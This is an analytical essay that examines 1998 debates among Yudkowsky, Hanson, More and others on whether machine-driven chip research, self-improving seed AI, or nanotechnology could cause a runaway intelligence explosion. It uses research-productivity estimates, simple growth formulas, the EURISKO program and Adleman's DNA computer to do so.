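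Two other errors could exaggerate the rise. The sample may miss some firms that did research in the early years. It also includes firms such as Broadcom and Analog Devices, whose spending may have little to do with the density of leading processors, and this would exaggerate the rise if that spending grew faster than the rest. Correcting either error would make ideas look less hard to find, which would support Yudkowsky's argument.

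Over the 43 years in which research effort rose eighteenfold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold, so the rise in effort is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument than it may seem. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft of the study, makes this point with slightly different numbers. The draft reported a 25-fold rise in researchers, and the comment counts 25 doublings in density since the early 1970s, a gain of 32 million times. *Must-Read* considers it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density should take 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did.

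At 6.8 per cent a year, each two-year doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before, so Yudkowsky's fifth premise, that every doubling takes the same amount of work, is false. But if researchers become twice as fast while their task grows by 15 per cent, they still finish in about 57 per cent of the previous time.

### How much harder ideas must get to prevent a runaway

Hanson had also asked for something more technical than figures. Hanson complained on the same day in September 1998 that what Yudkowsky had posted about timing was "suggestive prose" and not a technical analysis. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who wanted the elaborate equations of economic forecasters was out of luck, because such equations had never successfully predicted the course of the human race. He could fit a graph to past trends, he wrote, but it would be "a statistical lie". His caution is reasonable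 for a forecast of all human history. Chips are a narrower subject, and a short formula is enough to separate the points in dispute:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, R is the research input, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling the research multiplies progress by about 1.4. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, every doubling of A takes the same research effort. If β is 0.2, each doubling of A reduces what a given amount of research achieves by about 13 per cent. Yudkowsky's original argument has λ = 1 and β = 0.

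When machines do the research on the hardware they are improving, R rises with A. Setting R = A gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The ratio λ/β, written r, measures the returns to research as the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A finite-time singularity requires r to be greater than 1.

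We can estimate r from the history of chips. When a technology grows at a constant rate, the gain from additional research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. r is therefore the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. For chips that is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5, well above the threshold.

Chips are unusual in this respect. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 and find a β of about 0.2 for semiconductors, the lowest value among the technologies they describe as having diminishing returns. For the American economy as a whole, they find a β of 3.4, which corresponds to an r of about 0.3. If chips had had the same β as the whole economy, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would have been enough to prevent a runaway.

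The value of r determines whether the formula reaches infinity, but the waiting time also depends on λ, which past growth rates can't reveal. Bloom and colleagues found no consensus on its value. They chose 1 as their benchmark, tried 0.75 as a check, and described halving the growth rate of research effort, which amounts to setting λ at 0.5, as an extreme adjustment. If the first doubling takes T years and the machines move to new hardware after each doubling, the total is

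T / (1 − 2^(β − λ)).

The table applies this to T = 2 years and to several of their counts of research effort. In each row, β is calculated from r and the chosen λ.

| Count of research effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | r | Years to infinity if λ = 1 | Years to infinity if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas never get harder (β = 0) | – | unlimited | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| All firms, weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.3 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
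| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.1 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Highest count for the industry | 26-fold | 4.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.6 | 5.8 | 10.5 |

On the main estimate, harder ideas add about eight months to the original four years if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, the total roughly doubles, mostly because of the lower return on extra research rather than harder ideas. Even with λ at 0.1, the formula reaches infinity after about 37 years. As long as r stays at 5, harder ideas alone would only delay Yudkowsky's result.

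The same formula applies to an exchange between Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of extrapolating Moore's law. Yudkowsky asked why Kurzweil's graph kept to the old trend even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the work might get harder at the same rate as the machines got better at it. That would mean r equals exactly 1. Hanson's answer to Finney, that computing power would still double only every two years or so, needs the same assumption if the computers are doing the chip research. The evidence on chips gives no reason to expect r to be exactly 1.

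Yudkowsky's own rebuttal contains a mistake, though. He argued that if difficulty rose regularly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress, which they did. But engineers can achieve it despite any such rise if their numbers grow fast enough, as the figures for the whole economy illustrate. Elsewhere in the same paper he mentions a better argument, that computing power had taken less time to double than Intel's investment, which was also growing exponentially.

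The Moore's law growth that Yudkowsky extrapolated depended on a steady supply of new researchers. With λ = 1 and a fixed number of researchers, the formula gives about an eightyfold improvement over twenty years instead of a thousandfold one. Machines that double in speed would make up for a lack of new researchers many times over, so his conclusion survives the correction.

The estimate of r favours Yudkowsky's argument in two other ways. The 35 per cent is growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but his argument depends on minds that think faster. More transistors may let a machine run more researchers side by side without making any of them faster. The 6.8 per cent is growth in everything that research money buys, including equipment and materials, but machines that think faster speed up only the thinking.

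Suppose spending on everything has λ = 1, so β is about 0.2, but faster thinking alone has an exponent of only 0.5. The wait then rises to between ten and eleven years. If the exponent for thinking is below 0.2, there is no runaway. Sullivan's point also applies, because the more of the work computers already do, the less there is to gain from speeding up the people.

### Work that fast thinking can't shorten

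Even the fastest researchers would have to build or re-equip factories, make trial chips, physically test them and wait for the results. An exponent, however small, doesn't capture this limit, because it still allows enough thinking to make up for a shortage of everything else.

Yudkowsky recognised this limit in the example he used against extrapolating Moore's law. He imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and asked whether anyone would still expect them to take eighteen months to produce their next generation of hardware. They would surely take less time if those months are mostly spent thinking. But he applied the speed-up only to internal thinking that does not require "waiting on the external world", and making chips requires such waiting. The example therefore shows that the doubling time would shorten, but not by how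 much.

Suppose a quarter of each two-year doubling is work of this kind. Six months then stay fixed, and the other eighteen halve each time the machines double in speed. The first doubling takes 24 months, the second 15, the third 10½ and the fourth a little over 8. Later doublings approach six months each. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about eight years, instead of the four they would take if all the work sped up.

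This table varies the fixed share, assuming that λ = 1 and that ideas never get harder.

| Share of the first doubling that stays fixed | Lower limit on the doubling time | Time to a thousandfold gain | Eventual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 years | Unlimited |
| 5 per cent | 5 weeks | 4.8 years | About a thousandfold |
| 10 per cent | 10 weeks | 5.6 years | 32-fold |
| 25 per cent | 6 months | 8 years | Fourfold |
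| 50 per cent | 1 year | 12 years | Twofold |
| All | 2 years | 20 years | 1.4-fold |

With a 5 per cent share, growth would eventually be exponential, but so steep that its difference from a true runaway would hardly matter to anyone living through it. With a 50 per cent share, the machines would eventually double their speed every year, only twice as fast as under Moore's law.

Harder ideas slow progress only modestly if they require more thinking but no more physical work. In the example with a quarter fixed, increasing the thinking by 15 per cent with each doubling lengthens the time to a thousandfold gain from eight years to about eight and a half. The delay is much larger if the physical work also grows by 15 per cent with each doubling and none of the additional work can be done in parallel. The thousandfold gain then takes about thirteen and a half years, and the tenth doubling alone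 takes about twenty months, close to the pace when people did the research. This case is pessimistic, because chip makers with enough money can build several factories at once and run many tests side by side.

A defender of the argument could reply that the fixed part could shrink. Researchers with plenty of subjective time could plan their tests more carefully, replace some of them with simulations and design factories that are quicker to build. They could also start on the next generation before finishing the current one, although they would then miss some of what the current one would have taught them. These changes could lower the limit considerably. For speed to become infinite in a finite time, however, the physical steps would have to keep getting shorter with every doubling, fast enough that the waiting times added up to a finite total. Faster thinking doesn't guarantee that, and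 past progress in chips gives no evidence for it.

The fixed minimum time for building and testing chips therefore weakens Yudkowsky's argument more than any of the objections raised on the list in 1998. Hanson was right that progress had not risen in proportion to research, and Sullivan was right that the feedback had already begun. But given the returns that chip research has actually had, neither point stops the doubling time from shrinking towards zero. The minimum time does stop it, even if ideas never get harder to find and machines match the best human researchers, so the acceleration is large but limited.

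By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer wanted his case to depend on new chips. He counted setting up chip factories among the steps that involve a "long, unavoidable delay", and wrote that an AI undergoing an intelligence explosion should not prefer to wait years for the next generation of hardware. He expected it to gain more by improving its own code or renting additional computers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly argues that software could improve especially quickly because better programs can run on existing hardware, without waiting for manufacturing.

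## Self-improving software: the feedback that need not wait for faster chips

In September 1998, while the list was still disputing his argument about chips, Yudkowsky had already made a second argument, about software that rewrites itself. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered what he called a series of educated guesses about a seed AI, his term for a program that starts out less able than a human but can redesign itself and improves with each redesign. The guesses drew on the design in *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a long document he released on 7 September, when it was about half finished.

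Yudkowsky preferred building a seed AI to improving people because the cycle is shorter. The AI works directly on itself, while the human route has two stages, in which technology makes people cleverer and they then improve the technology. He also thought the methods he knew of for making people cleverer would take years and would have to begin in infancy.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

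Yudkowsky described the program using three quantities. Power is the raw computing available to it. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from each unit of power, which depends on how well its code is written. Intelligence is what it can do as a result, including how well it can write code.

Power stays fixed for months at a time. It creeps up as Moore's law delivers better machines, and it rises sharply only once the program is clever enough to advance technology itself, by improving circuits or helping with nanotechnology, for example. Even a program that spread across the whole Internet would have a definite maximum to work with. In the meantime, the program can improve in four steps:

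1. It finds a way to make its code do the same work with fewer operations.
2. Its efficiency rises, which frees some of its power.
3. It spends the freed power on wider searches or new abilities, and so becomes more intelligent.
4. Being more intelligent, it finds improvements that it missed before, and returns to the first step.

Yudkowsky named three possible outcomes for this loop. At a bottleneck, each gain in intelligence adds so little efficiency that the process stops. At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, so the loop sustains itself on the same hardware. At the Singularity Point, the program can also increase its power, and efficiency and power together sustain the growth. "Singularity" here means runaway growth, not just the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He left open whether the growth would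 continue forever, reach infinity at a finite date or stop unimaginably far above the human level.

He gave no figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a program's intelligence is 100 on some scale, its first improvement adds 10 points, and each gain leads to another that is a constant multiple of the last.

| Each gain as a multiple of the one before | Level after 10 gains | Level after 50 gains | Ceiling |
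|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 196 | 495 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 200 | 600 | None |
| 1.1 | 259 | 11,739 | None |

If each gain is a fixed multiple of the one before and that multiple is below 1, the total approaches a ceiling, which is a bottleneck. If the multiple is 1 or above, the total keeps growing, as happens past the Transcend Point. Running the same program on a faster computer produces the gains sooner but doesn't raise the ceiling. Unlike in the argument about chips, where extra speed was itself the improvement, each improvement here has to help the program find the next one.

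Power can still change the outcome if the program uses it to think better as well as faster. If intelligence is simply power times efficiency, the multiple in the table is

g = P × dE/dI,

where P is power and dE/dI is the efficiency gained for each extra point of intelligence. Doubling the power then doubles g at any given level of intelligence, which could turn a multiple of 0.6 into 1.2. Yudkowsky did not write this formula, but it fits his remarks that the Transcend Point almost certainly needs some minimum of power, and that changing the amount of power might put a bottleneck almost anywhere.

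### Stalls and leaps, with nothing in between

Yudkowsky expected progress to come in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He told Hanson on 8 September that any slow improvement would come from human help or added power. Each gain would either be enough to keep self-improvement going or not, and he thought an even balance between the two was unlikely.

His main reason was that repeating the same optimization gains little. A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes that code faster. If it processes its own code, it becomes a faster compiler, but a second pass adds little further improvement. Yudkowsky argued that a small gain therefore exhausts the method that produced it, while a large one frees enough power for a major redesign, which opens up new methods.

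Yudkowsky also argued that, because computers work at speeds so unlike the brain's, a given version of the program would either realize its whole potential within a few hours or get bogged down in work that would take centuries. In either case, its programmers would change something and run it again. He thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a leap unfolded at a pace people would see as steady progress, though he allowed that this might happen if programmers were unable to work on anything that moved much faster or slower.

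Hanson wanted to know why a breakthrough was plausible and not merely possible. He restated the model in symbols, with separate functions for how fast the AI could improve its power, its code and its intelligence. He pointed out that growth depends on the shape of these functions. One shape makes it slower than exponential, another makes it faster, and many shapes fit neither description. Yudkowsky (1998) accepted the symbols in *AI big wins*, a reply he forwarded to the list on 1 October. He then claimed that for any reasonable function of intelligence and code quality, the resulting curve is "either flat or sharp".

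This is mathematically wrong. If a program improves at a rate proportional to the square root of its level, the level grows roughly with the square of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. Gains can also shrink without the level ever reaching a ceiling. In the example above, gains of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on would eventually take the program past any level, but it would need more than 12,000 of them to get from 100 to 200. Even when each gain is a constant multiple of the last, a multiple just below 1 can still produce a large improvement. With a multiple of 0.99, the program ends up at eleven times its starting level. Yudkowsky needed evidence that real programs avoid this middle range, which can't come from the equations alone.

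Hanson expected the gains to shrink because an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself would start with the easiest and most promising. As it improved, it could test and carry out each idea faster, but the remaining ideas would be harder and more of them would fail. Yudkowsky welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. He replied that a more intelligent program would write itself a new list, and that if it couldn't, it had reached a bottleneck. Hanson saw no difference from the other ways intelligence had grown, since people had also kept adding new ideas without producing faster-than-exponential growth. He granted the "potential" for an explosion but asked for an argument that it would happen.

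Yudkowsky gave one reason why human history might be a poor guide. He thought human progress is steady because a society has many mediocre researchers, some good ones and a rare genius, so bursts of progress don't last and obstacles are eventually overcome. An AI, he argued, has a single level of intelligence. He imagined a physics community made up of Newtons, which would quickly discover everything a Newton could and then stop until it somehow became a community of Einsteins. He also compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder whose arms grow longer with each new rung. If the climber can't reach the next rung after a few tries, more tries won't help, and somebody else has to give the climber a boost.

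The ladder image explains why progress might be jerky, but not how far apart the rungs are. The same series of gains fits both Hanson's list and Yudkowsky's ladder. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the multiple is above 1, and neither had measured it.

### Why the leap should carry the program past human level

Yudkowsky expected the seed AI to get stuck, while still below human level, at the point of understanding its own architecture, which is the way a program divides work among its parts and passes results between them. Until a program understands its architecture, it can only speed up what it already does. Once it does understand, it can write new abilities or design a better AI outright, and he expected the seed AI to then "go all the way". He called it just a guess that this would be the last bottleneck.

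He did not expect another stall at the human level, because he thought a machine with every human ability would already be well beyond humans. It would combine conscious thought with the speed and precision of ordinary computing, which he called the AI Advantage. His example was a combination of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. Programming would gain even more. People can easily imagine a rotating object because part of the brain specializes in vision, but no part specializes in code. An AI could have such a part and see what a stretch of code does as directly as people see shapes.

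Sceptics usually granted that Moore's law would supply enough computing power but doubted that anyone would know what to do with it. Yudkowsky asked instead what would follow if clumsy programmers needed far more computing power than the brain uses. A crude seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power and run very slowly on a tenth of the Internet of twenty years later. If it then became as efficient as the brain in its use of hardware, it would need only 1 per cent of that hardware to match its earlier intelligence. The other 99 per cent would be free for further improvement, without any new chips.

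This is a good argument about how much room a program has to improve. The brain shows that human-level thinking can run on one brain's worth of computing power, so a program that needs a hundred times as much must be wasting most of it. But the program may not be able to find the waste, since the people who wrote it also knew about the brain's example and still couldn't match it. Even if it could, removing the waste might make the same mind run a hundred times as fast, which Vinge would have called weak superhumanity, without making it any better at redesigning itself.

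Yudkowsky also considered the opposite case, in which human programmers turn out to be more efficient than the process that wires the brain. The first seed AI might then reach roughly human ability with a tenth of the brain's computing power. It would have no spare hardware and might not know how to improve on its programmers' code. It could stay at the human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computing power, before it broke through. He thought this delay could last ten years at most. With a doubling every 18 months, computing power grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so in this case self-improvement would have to wait for faster chips.

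### Max More's objection

Yudkowsky thought the best objection came from Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, More wrote that he had no doubt people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. Human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence, he argued, and had not used it to reach a higher level. One AI might think much faster than one person, but many people can divide up the work. Without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, he thought, faster thinking would make no major difference. Great improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

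Yudkowsky strengthened the objection before answering it. He observed that all humans are about equally intelligent, which might be a coincidence, or might mean that the human level is a bottleneck for every kind of mind. He thought "the same place as all the other sentients" was not a bad guess for where AIs would stop improving. He admitted that evolution gave the idea some support, and that it followed in part from his own page "Algernon's Law", where he argued that evolution would already have adopted any simple improvement to the brain that had no drawbacks.

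He replied that brains don't redesign themselves. Genes direct the process that wires the brain, which is nothing like human intelligence and isn't guided by it. A person who becomes cleverer doesn't get a better-wired brain as a result, so there is no feedback loop. If there is a bottleneck, it is in the wiring process. He told Hanson that in evolution, "A" is optimized by "B", but in a seed AI, "C" is optimized by "C".

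Yudkowsky also claimed that human intelligence is easy to raise by giving more neurons to a particular ability. Brains don't grow larger, in his account, because extra neurons need more food and, past some point, don't improve survival enough to make up for it. His evidence was thin. He assigned the claim a high probability based on what he had personally witnessed, and conceded that it would be hard to prove without further experiments.

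The reply answers the version of the objection that Yudkowsky had constructed. If people are about equally intelligent because the same evolved process wires all their brains on a similar supply of food, their similarity is little evidence of how far a mind could get by editing its own design. The reply is weaker against what More wrote. More's evidence was that human-level minds had studied intelligence without learning how to produce more of it, which bears on how hard the research is, regardless of what wires the researchers' brains.

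Yudkowsky's better answer to More is the AI Advantage. A program could inspect its own code, try a change, measure the result and undo it, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a living brain. More's premise also supports Yudkowsky's argument, because people who had built a human-level AI would have learned much more about intelligence than anyone knew in 1998. But testing ideas quickly only helps a program that has good ideas to test, and its first ideas would be those its makers had already tried.

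The two men also disagreed less than their language suggests. Yudkowsky wrote twice that More could be right. His second case, in which an AI stays at human ability for up to ten years, falls within the range More had in mind. *Singularity Analysis* doesn't explain why the limit is ten years instead of thirty.

### EURISKO

Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions rested on, if not on comparison with other ways intelligence has grown. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the AI and this was how he thought it would work. Nobody had built it, and when a reader asked in June 1999 whether he had started, he replied that he had been thinking about it a lot but first had to make sure there was an Internet capable of running it and programmers capable of writing it.

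The closest thing to a working example of self-improving software was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began developing at Stanford University in 1976. In his comment for Hanson's discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have put the chance of a Singularity at 5 per cent when Lenat ran EURISKO.

EURISKO worked with heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next and which results deserve attention. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program grew out of an earlier one called AM, which explored mathematics by making small changes to definitions written in the programming language Lisp. Lisp suits mathematics so well that these changes often produced another useful definition. Lenat expected AM to discover new heuristics in the same way, but small changes to heuristics almost always produced useless rules. So he invented a language that split each heuristic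 into dozens of separate entries for its conditions, actions and other properties. After that, small changes usually produced something meaningful. Because EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, it could apply them to one another.

Lenat tried EURISKO in eight fields, including number theory, Lisp programming and the design of three-dimensional chips. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, by Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, reports three experiments in chip design that yielded some novel designs and design rules. The program's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction wargame with more than a hundred pages of rules, in which players spend a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, from weapons to types of damage, and EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted its ratings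 of the equipment. For example, many simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to energy guns, and the program lowered its rating of these guns from 500 to 100.

The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although Lenat reported that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. The organizers then changed the rules, which cancelled most of the fleet's peculiar advantages. EURISKO produced a different fleet, which won in 1982.

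Designing fleets is a different task from self-improvement. Lenat had stored EURISKO's control code as concepts so that the program could modify that too, but these changes "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to its inadequate mastery of programming. EURISKO could therefore improve some of its rules but failed to improve its control code, the step the seed AI most needs. It also lacked knowledge. LessWrong's article on the program notes that every new field required many new concepts and starting heuristics. This led Lenat to begin Cyc, a long project to write down millions of pieces of common sense for a computer.

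Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite lessons from EURISKO. Yudkowsky thought it had stalled because it couldn't program new fields for itself, and he took this as historical evidence that architecture was a bottleneck. Hanson objected that Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big insights, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. "Lenat's wrong," Yudkowsky replied, arguing that Cyc had failed all its major goals. But the failure of one attempt to collect knowledge doesn't show that a big insight would have done better.

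A year later, Yudkowsky explained the problem more fully while discussing another self-improving program that had run out of improvements. He wrote that such programs have a limited set of heuristics, which can make only a limited set of improvements. The improved heuristics may work faster, but they don't improve anything in a new way. He also thought EURISKO's parts were too simple and too similar to what they were supposed to improve. His own design was meant to avoid this by having the entire system work on one specialized module at a time.

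Lenat's account of the new language supports Yudkowsky's point about the stall, since the program got past its first obstacle only after Lenat himself rebuilt its foundations. But EURISKO offers no precedent for what comes after the stall. Its gains shrank, and as of 1998 no program had shown gains that did not shrink.

Even the part about shrinking gains was hard to check for forty years. White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that few people had seen the programs run. Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself, left technical details out of his papers, and in later decades said he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, White_Flame and others found the files in an archive of Stanford's old computer system, no longer protected by a password. Another programmer has since got EURISKO running with almost no changes. Researchers can now study how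 the program works, and the tournaments were public. But they can't tell from the code how much Lenat steered the program between runs or how many of its suggestions he threw away, so the size of EURISKO's own contribution remains uncertain.

### A forecast without a curve

Yudkowsky refused to draw Hanson a graph combining EURISKO's runs with past trends in computing power, human intelligence and economic revolutions. He wrote that he had enough confidence in his rough models and would not dress them in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear".

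This was honest, since nobody had a unit for a program's intelligence or efficiency, and EURISKO's ratings of its own ideas measured neither. Bloom and colleagues could later estimate the returns on chip research from transistor counts and research spending over 43 years, but for self-improving software there was nothing to count. Without units, nobody can say in advance where the Transcend Point lies, or tell a program just short of it from one that will never get there. Fifteen years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue, which is roughly the unknown multiple in the table above.

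Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving AI would advance in leaps and stalls is hard to test. It would seem to be refuted if a program left alone on fixed hardware improved itself slowly and steadily for years. But he had told Hanson that if a slow AI reworked its code line by line, this would really be "a large jump in slow motion". If steady progress counts as a leap and a halt counts as a bottleneck, hardly any record of a program's progress could prove him wrong. His ten-year limit is easier to test because it sets a deadline, but the ten years begin when a seed AI reaches human ability, and he gave no test for deciding when that has happened.

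## Would nanotechnology and molecular computers hasten it?

However fast machines can design chips, they still have to wait for a factory to make them. Many people on the Extropians list expected molecular nanotechnology, K. Eric Drexler's proposal for manufacturing with machines that place molecules precisely, to remove the wait altogether. They made three claims for it, and often ran them together:

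- Computers with molecular parts would provide human-equivalent hardware sooner than ordinary chips could.
- A new AI could use molecular manufacturing to multiply its hardware within days.
- Nanotechnology would bring about a singularity by itself, without AI.

A good molecular switch might be enough to build a brain-sized computer, but multiplying computers within days requires a different invention, a machine that can copy itself.

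### Drexler's machines

Drexler, an American engineer, presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and published his calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). Microcircuits have parts measured in millionths of a metre, and molecules are about a thousand times smaller. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of the first book, Drexler (2023) predicts that engineers will build both "nanocircuits and nanomachines" at the molecular scale. In *Looking Forward*, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found, asks readers to imagine an automated factory with conveyor belts and robot arms, but a million times smaller and working a million times faster.

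The central machine is the assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes Drexler's description of an advanced one with a million atoms and as many as ten thousand moving parts. Its arms would build things, including copies of itself, "an atom or a section at a time". The book also quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who compares an assembler to a programmable enzyme. An enzyme is a molecule in a living cell that brings other molecules together so that they react. An assembler would do the same under instructions.

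Drexler's best-known computer design is mechanical. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains that one sliding rod with a knob crosses a second knobbed rod at right angles. The first rod's position stands for a 0 or a 1 and determines whether the second rod can slide. Each crossing does the job of a transistor, and enough of them can carry out any calculation. Drexler expected molecular electronics to be faster, but he used moving parts, which were easier to analyse, to show the minimum that should be possible.

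*Nanosystems* gives these estimates for what such machines could do:

| Quantity | Drexler's estimate |
|---|---|
| Time for a logic gate to switch | About 0.1 nanosecond |
| Energy lost each time it switches | Less than 10⁻²¹ joule |
| Instructions per second for each watt | 10¹⁶ |
| Heat that cooling could remove from a cubic centimetre | About 100,000 watts |
| Time for a manufacturing system to double itself | Less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours |

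The energy figure can be lower than the physical minimum for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joule at room temperature, because most of the computer's steps erase nothing. Drexler's rods can slide back the way they came, so the computer has to spend the full energy of erasing only when it clears its memory.

In his open letter of November 1996, Yudkowsky put the brain's speed at 10¹⁷ operations per second. If we count an instruction as an operation, Drexler's computer would match that on ten watts, about half the power a brain uses. A cubic centimetre of it, running as hot as the cooling allows, would match ten thousand brains. These figures all come from calculations, since nobody has built the machine.

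### A shortcut to human-equivalent hardware

In November 1996 Eugene Leitl, a member of the list, replied to Yudkowsky that computer power was not doubling every two years. He thought conventional machines were already "in the saturation zone". Memory was hardly getting faster, and designers hid the problem with tricks that made computers harder to predict and to program. His home computer of two generations earlier had been ready to use in about a second, while his current one needed layers of software before he could begin. He expected one more jump when machines with many processors became common. After that, chip makers would reach the limits of printing circuits with light, and everyone would have to wait for nanotechnology.

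Leitl also estimated that a personal computer of the time had about the computing power of a hundred nerve cells working at their natural speed. A brain has roughly a hundred billion nerve cells, so a desktop machine fell short by a factor of a billion. The letter ten days later implies a similar gap, though the two men differed over how it would close. The letter gives current computing power as 10¹² operations per second, only 100,000 times less than a brain, but that was the speed of the largest supercomputers. A good personal computer managed a few hundred million operations per second, which puts it about as far behind the brain as Leitl said.

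If supercomputer power doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of 100,000 in 25 years, so supercomputers would match the brain in about 2021. If Drexler's computers had arrived between 2010 and 2015, they would have brought that date forward by only six to eleven years. But if Leitl was right about saturation, supercomputers could not have matched the brain without nanotechnology.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky expected several "sharp spikes" in progress, caused by nanotechnology, quantum computing and self-improving software. Together these would be more than enough to upset the world on which Moore's law depended. He admitted to having only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and relied on Drexler for the physics. If Drexler doubted that anyone could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him that programming them seemed more likely than nanotechnology itself. He knew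 of nobody who understood every field well enough to work out the whole course of events, but the experts all seemed to think that their own field would not fail.

This is weak support for a forecast that needs both fields to succeed. Each specialist is confident about the part he knows, and probably most enthusiastic about it too, while nobody has examined the combination. An article published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, shows the same pattern from the other side. Its writers say they cannot tell how soon, if ever, a machine will think like a human, because they are not experts on AI, but as experts on advanced nanotechnology they feel safe in calling general-purpose molecular manufacturing likely.

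In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson compared Vinge with Drexler, who had written extensively about nanotechnology and privately held dramatic opinions about how soon it would come and how fast the world would then change. Hanson complained that, as far as he knew, Drexler had never defended those opinions in public. *Nanosystems* argues that certain machines are possible, and a chemist can check that argument, but the book contains no comparable argument about when anyone will build them. Readers who trusted Drexler's physics therefore had no reason to trust his dates as much.

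In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Anders Sandberg wrote that Moore's law seemed to lead to molecular-sized components around 2020. If nanotechnology was late and these components weren't ready until 2030, he thought the industry wouldn't wait. It might switch to large numbers of processors working together, or write software that wasted less power. By the time molecular chips were feasible, the computer business might have gone in another direction.

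Sandberg came closest to predicting what happened. Conventional chips kept improving for decades, with more and more of the gain coming from processors working in parallel, and supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ operations per second in 2018. Leitl was right about the move to parallel machines and about slow memory, which is still a problem, but wrong that progress had to wait for nanotechnology. Molecular components did not bring human-equivalent hardware sooner, because conventional chips reached that level first.

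### Adleman's test tube

One form of molecular computing already worked by 1994, when Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used DNA to solve a puzzle about seven cities joined by one-way flights. The task was to find a route from a given start to a given end that visited every city exactly once.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and each kind sticks to one particular partner. A strand will therefore stick to another strand whose bases match it. Adleman used this as follows:

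1. He gave each city a random sequence of 20 bases. For each flight he made a strand that combined the second half of the departure city's sequence with the first half of the arrival city's.
2. He mixed trillions of copies of these strands with others that matched the cities. The matching strands held the flights end to end, so that they joined into long molecules, each one a random route across the map.
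3. He copied the molecules with the right start and end many times over, until they swamped the rest.
4. He sorted the molecules by length and kept those that were seven cities long.
5. He fished out the ones that contained the first city, then from those the ones that contained the second, and so on through all seven.

Any remaining molecule encoded a correct route. The laboratory work took about a week, though a person can solve the same puzzle with a pencil in about a minute.

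DNA computing was attractive for its scale. Adleman estimated that about 10¹⁴ strands had joined at once in the second step, and that one joule could power 2 × 10¹⁹ such operations, compared with about 10⁹ per joule for the supercomputers of the day. DNA was therefore already close to the physical limit of energy efficiency, and more efficient than Drexler's proposed mechanical computer.

The comparison overstates DNA's advantage, though, because every possible route needs its own molecule, and the number of routes grows far faster than the number of cities. The computer scientist Juris Hartmanis calculated in 1995 that the same method would need more than the Earth's weight in DNA for 200 cities. Mistakes also accumulate, because strands sometimes stick where they shouldn't. In 2002 Adleman's group solved a logic puzzle with about a million candidate answers, but ordinary computers handle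 far larger ones.

DNA computing is also poorly suited to thinking. Adleman's method performs one massively parallel step, then needs hours of laboratory work before the next. Thinking requires many steps in sequence, each depending on the last. In Yudkowsky's argument, researchers gain by thinking faster, so a DNA computer would be the wrong kind of computer however large it was.

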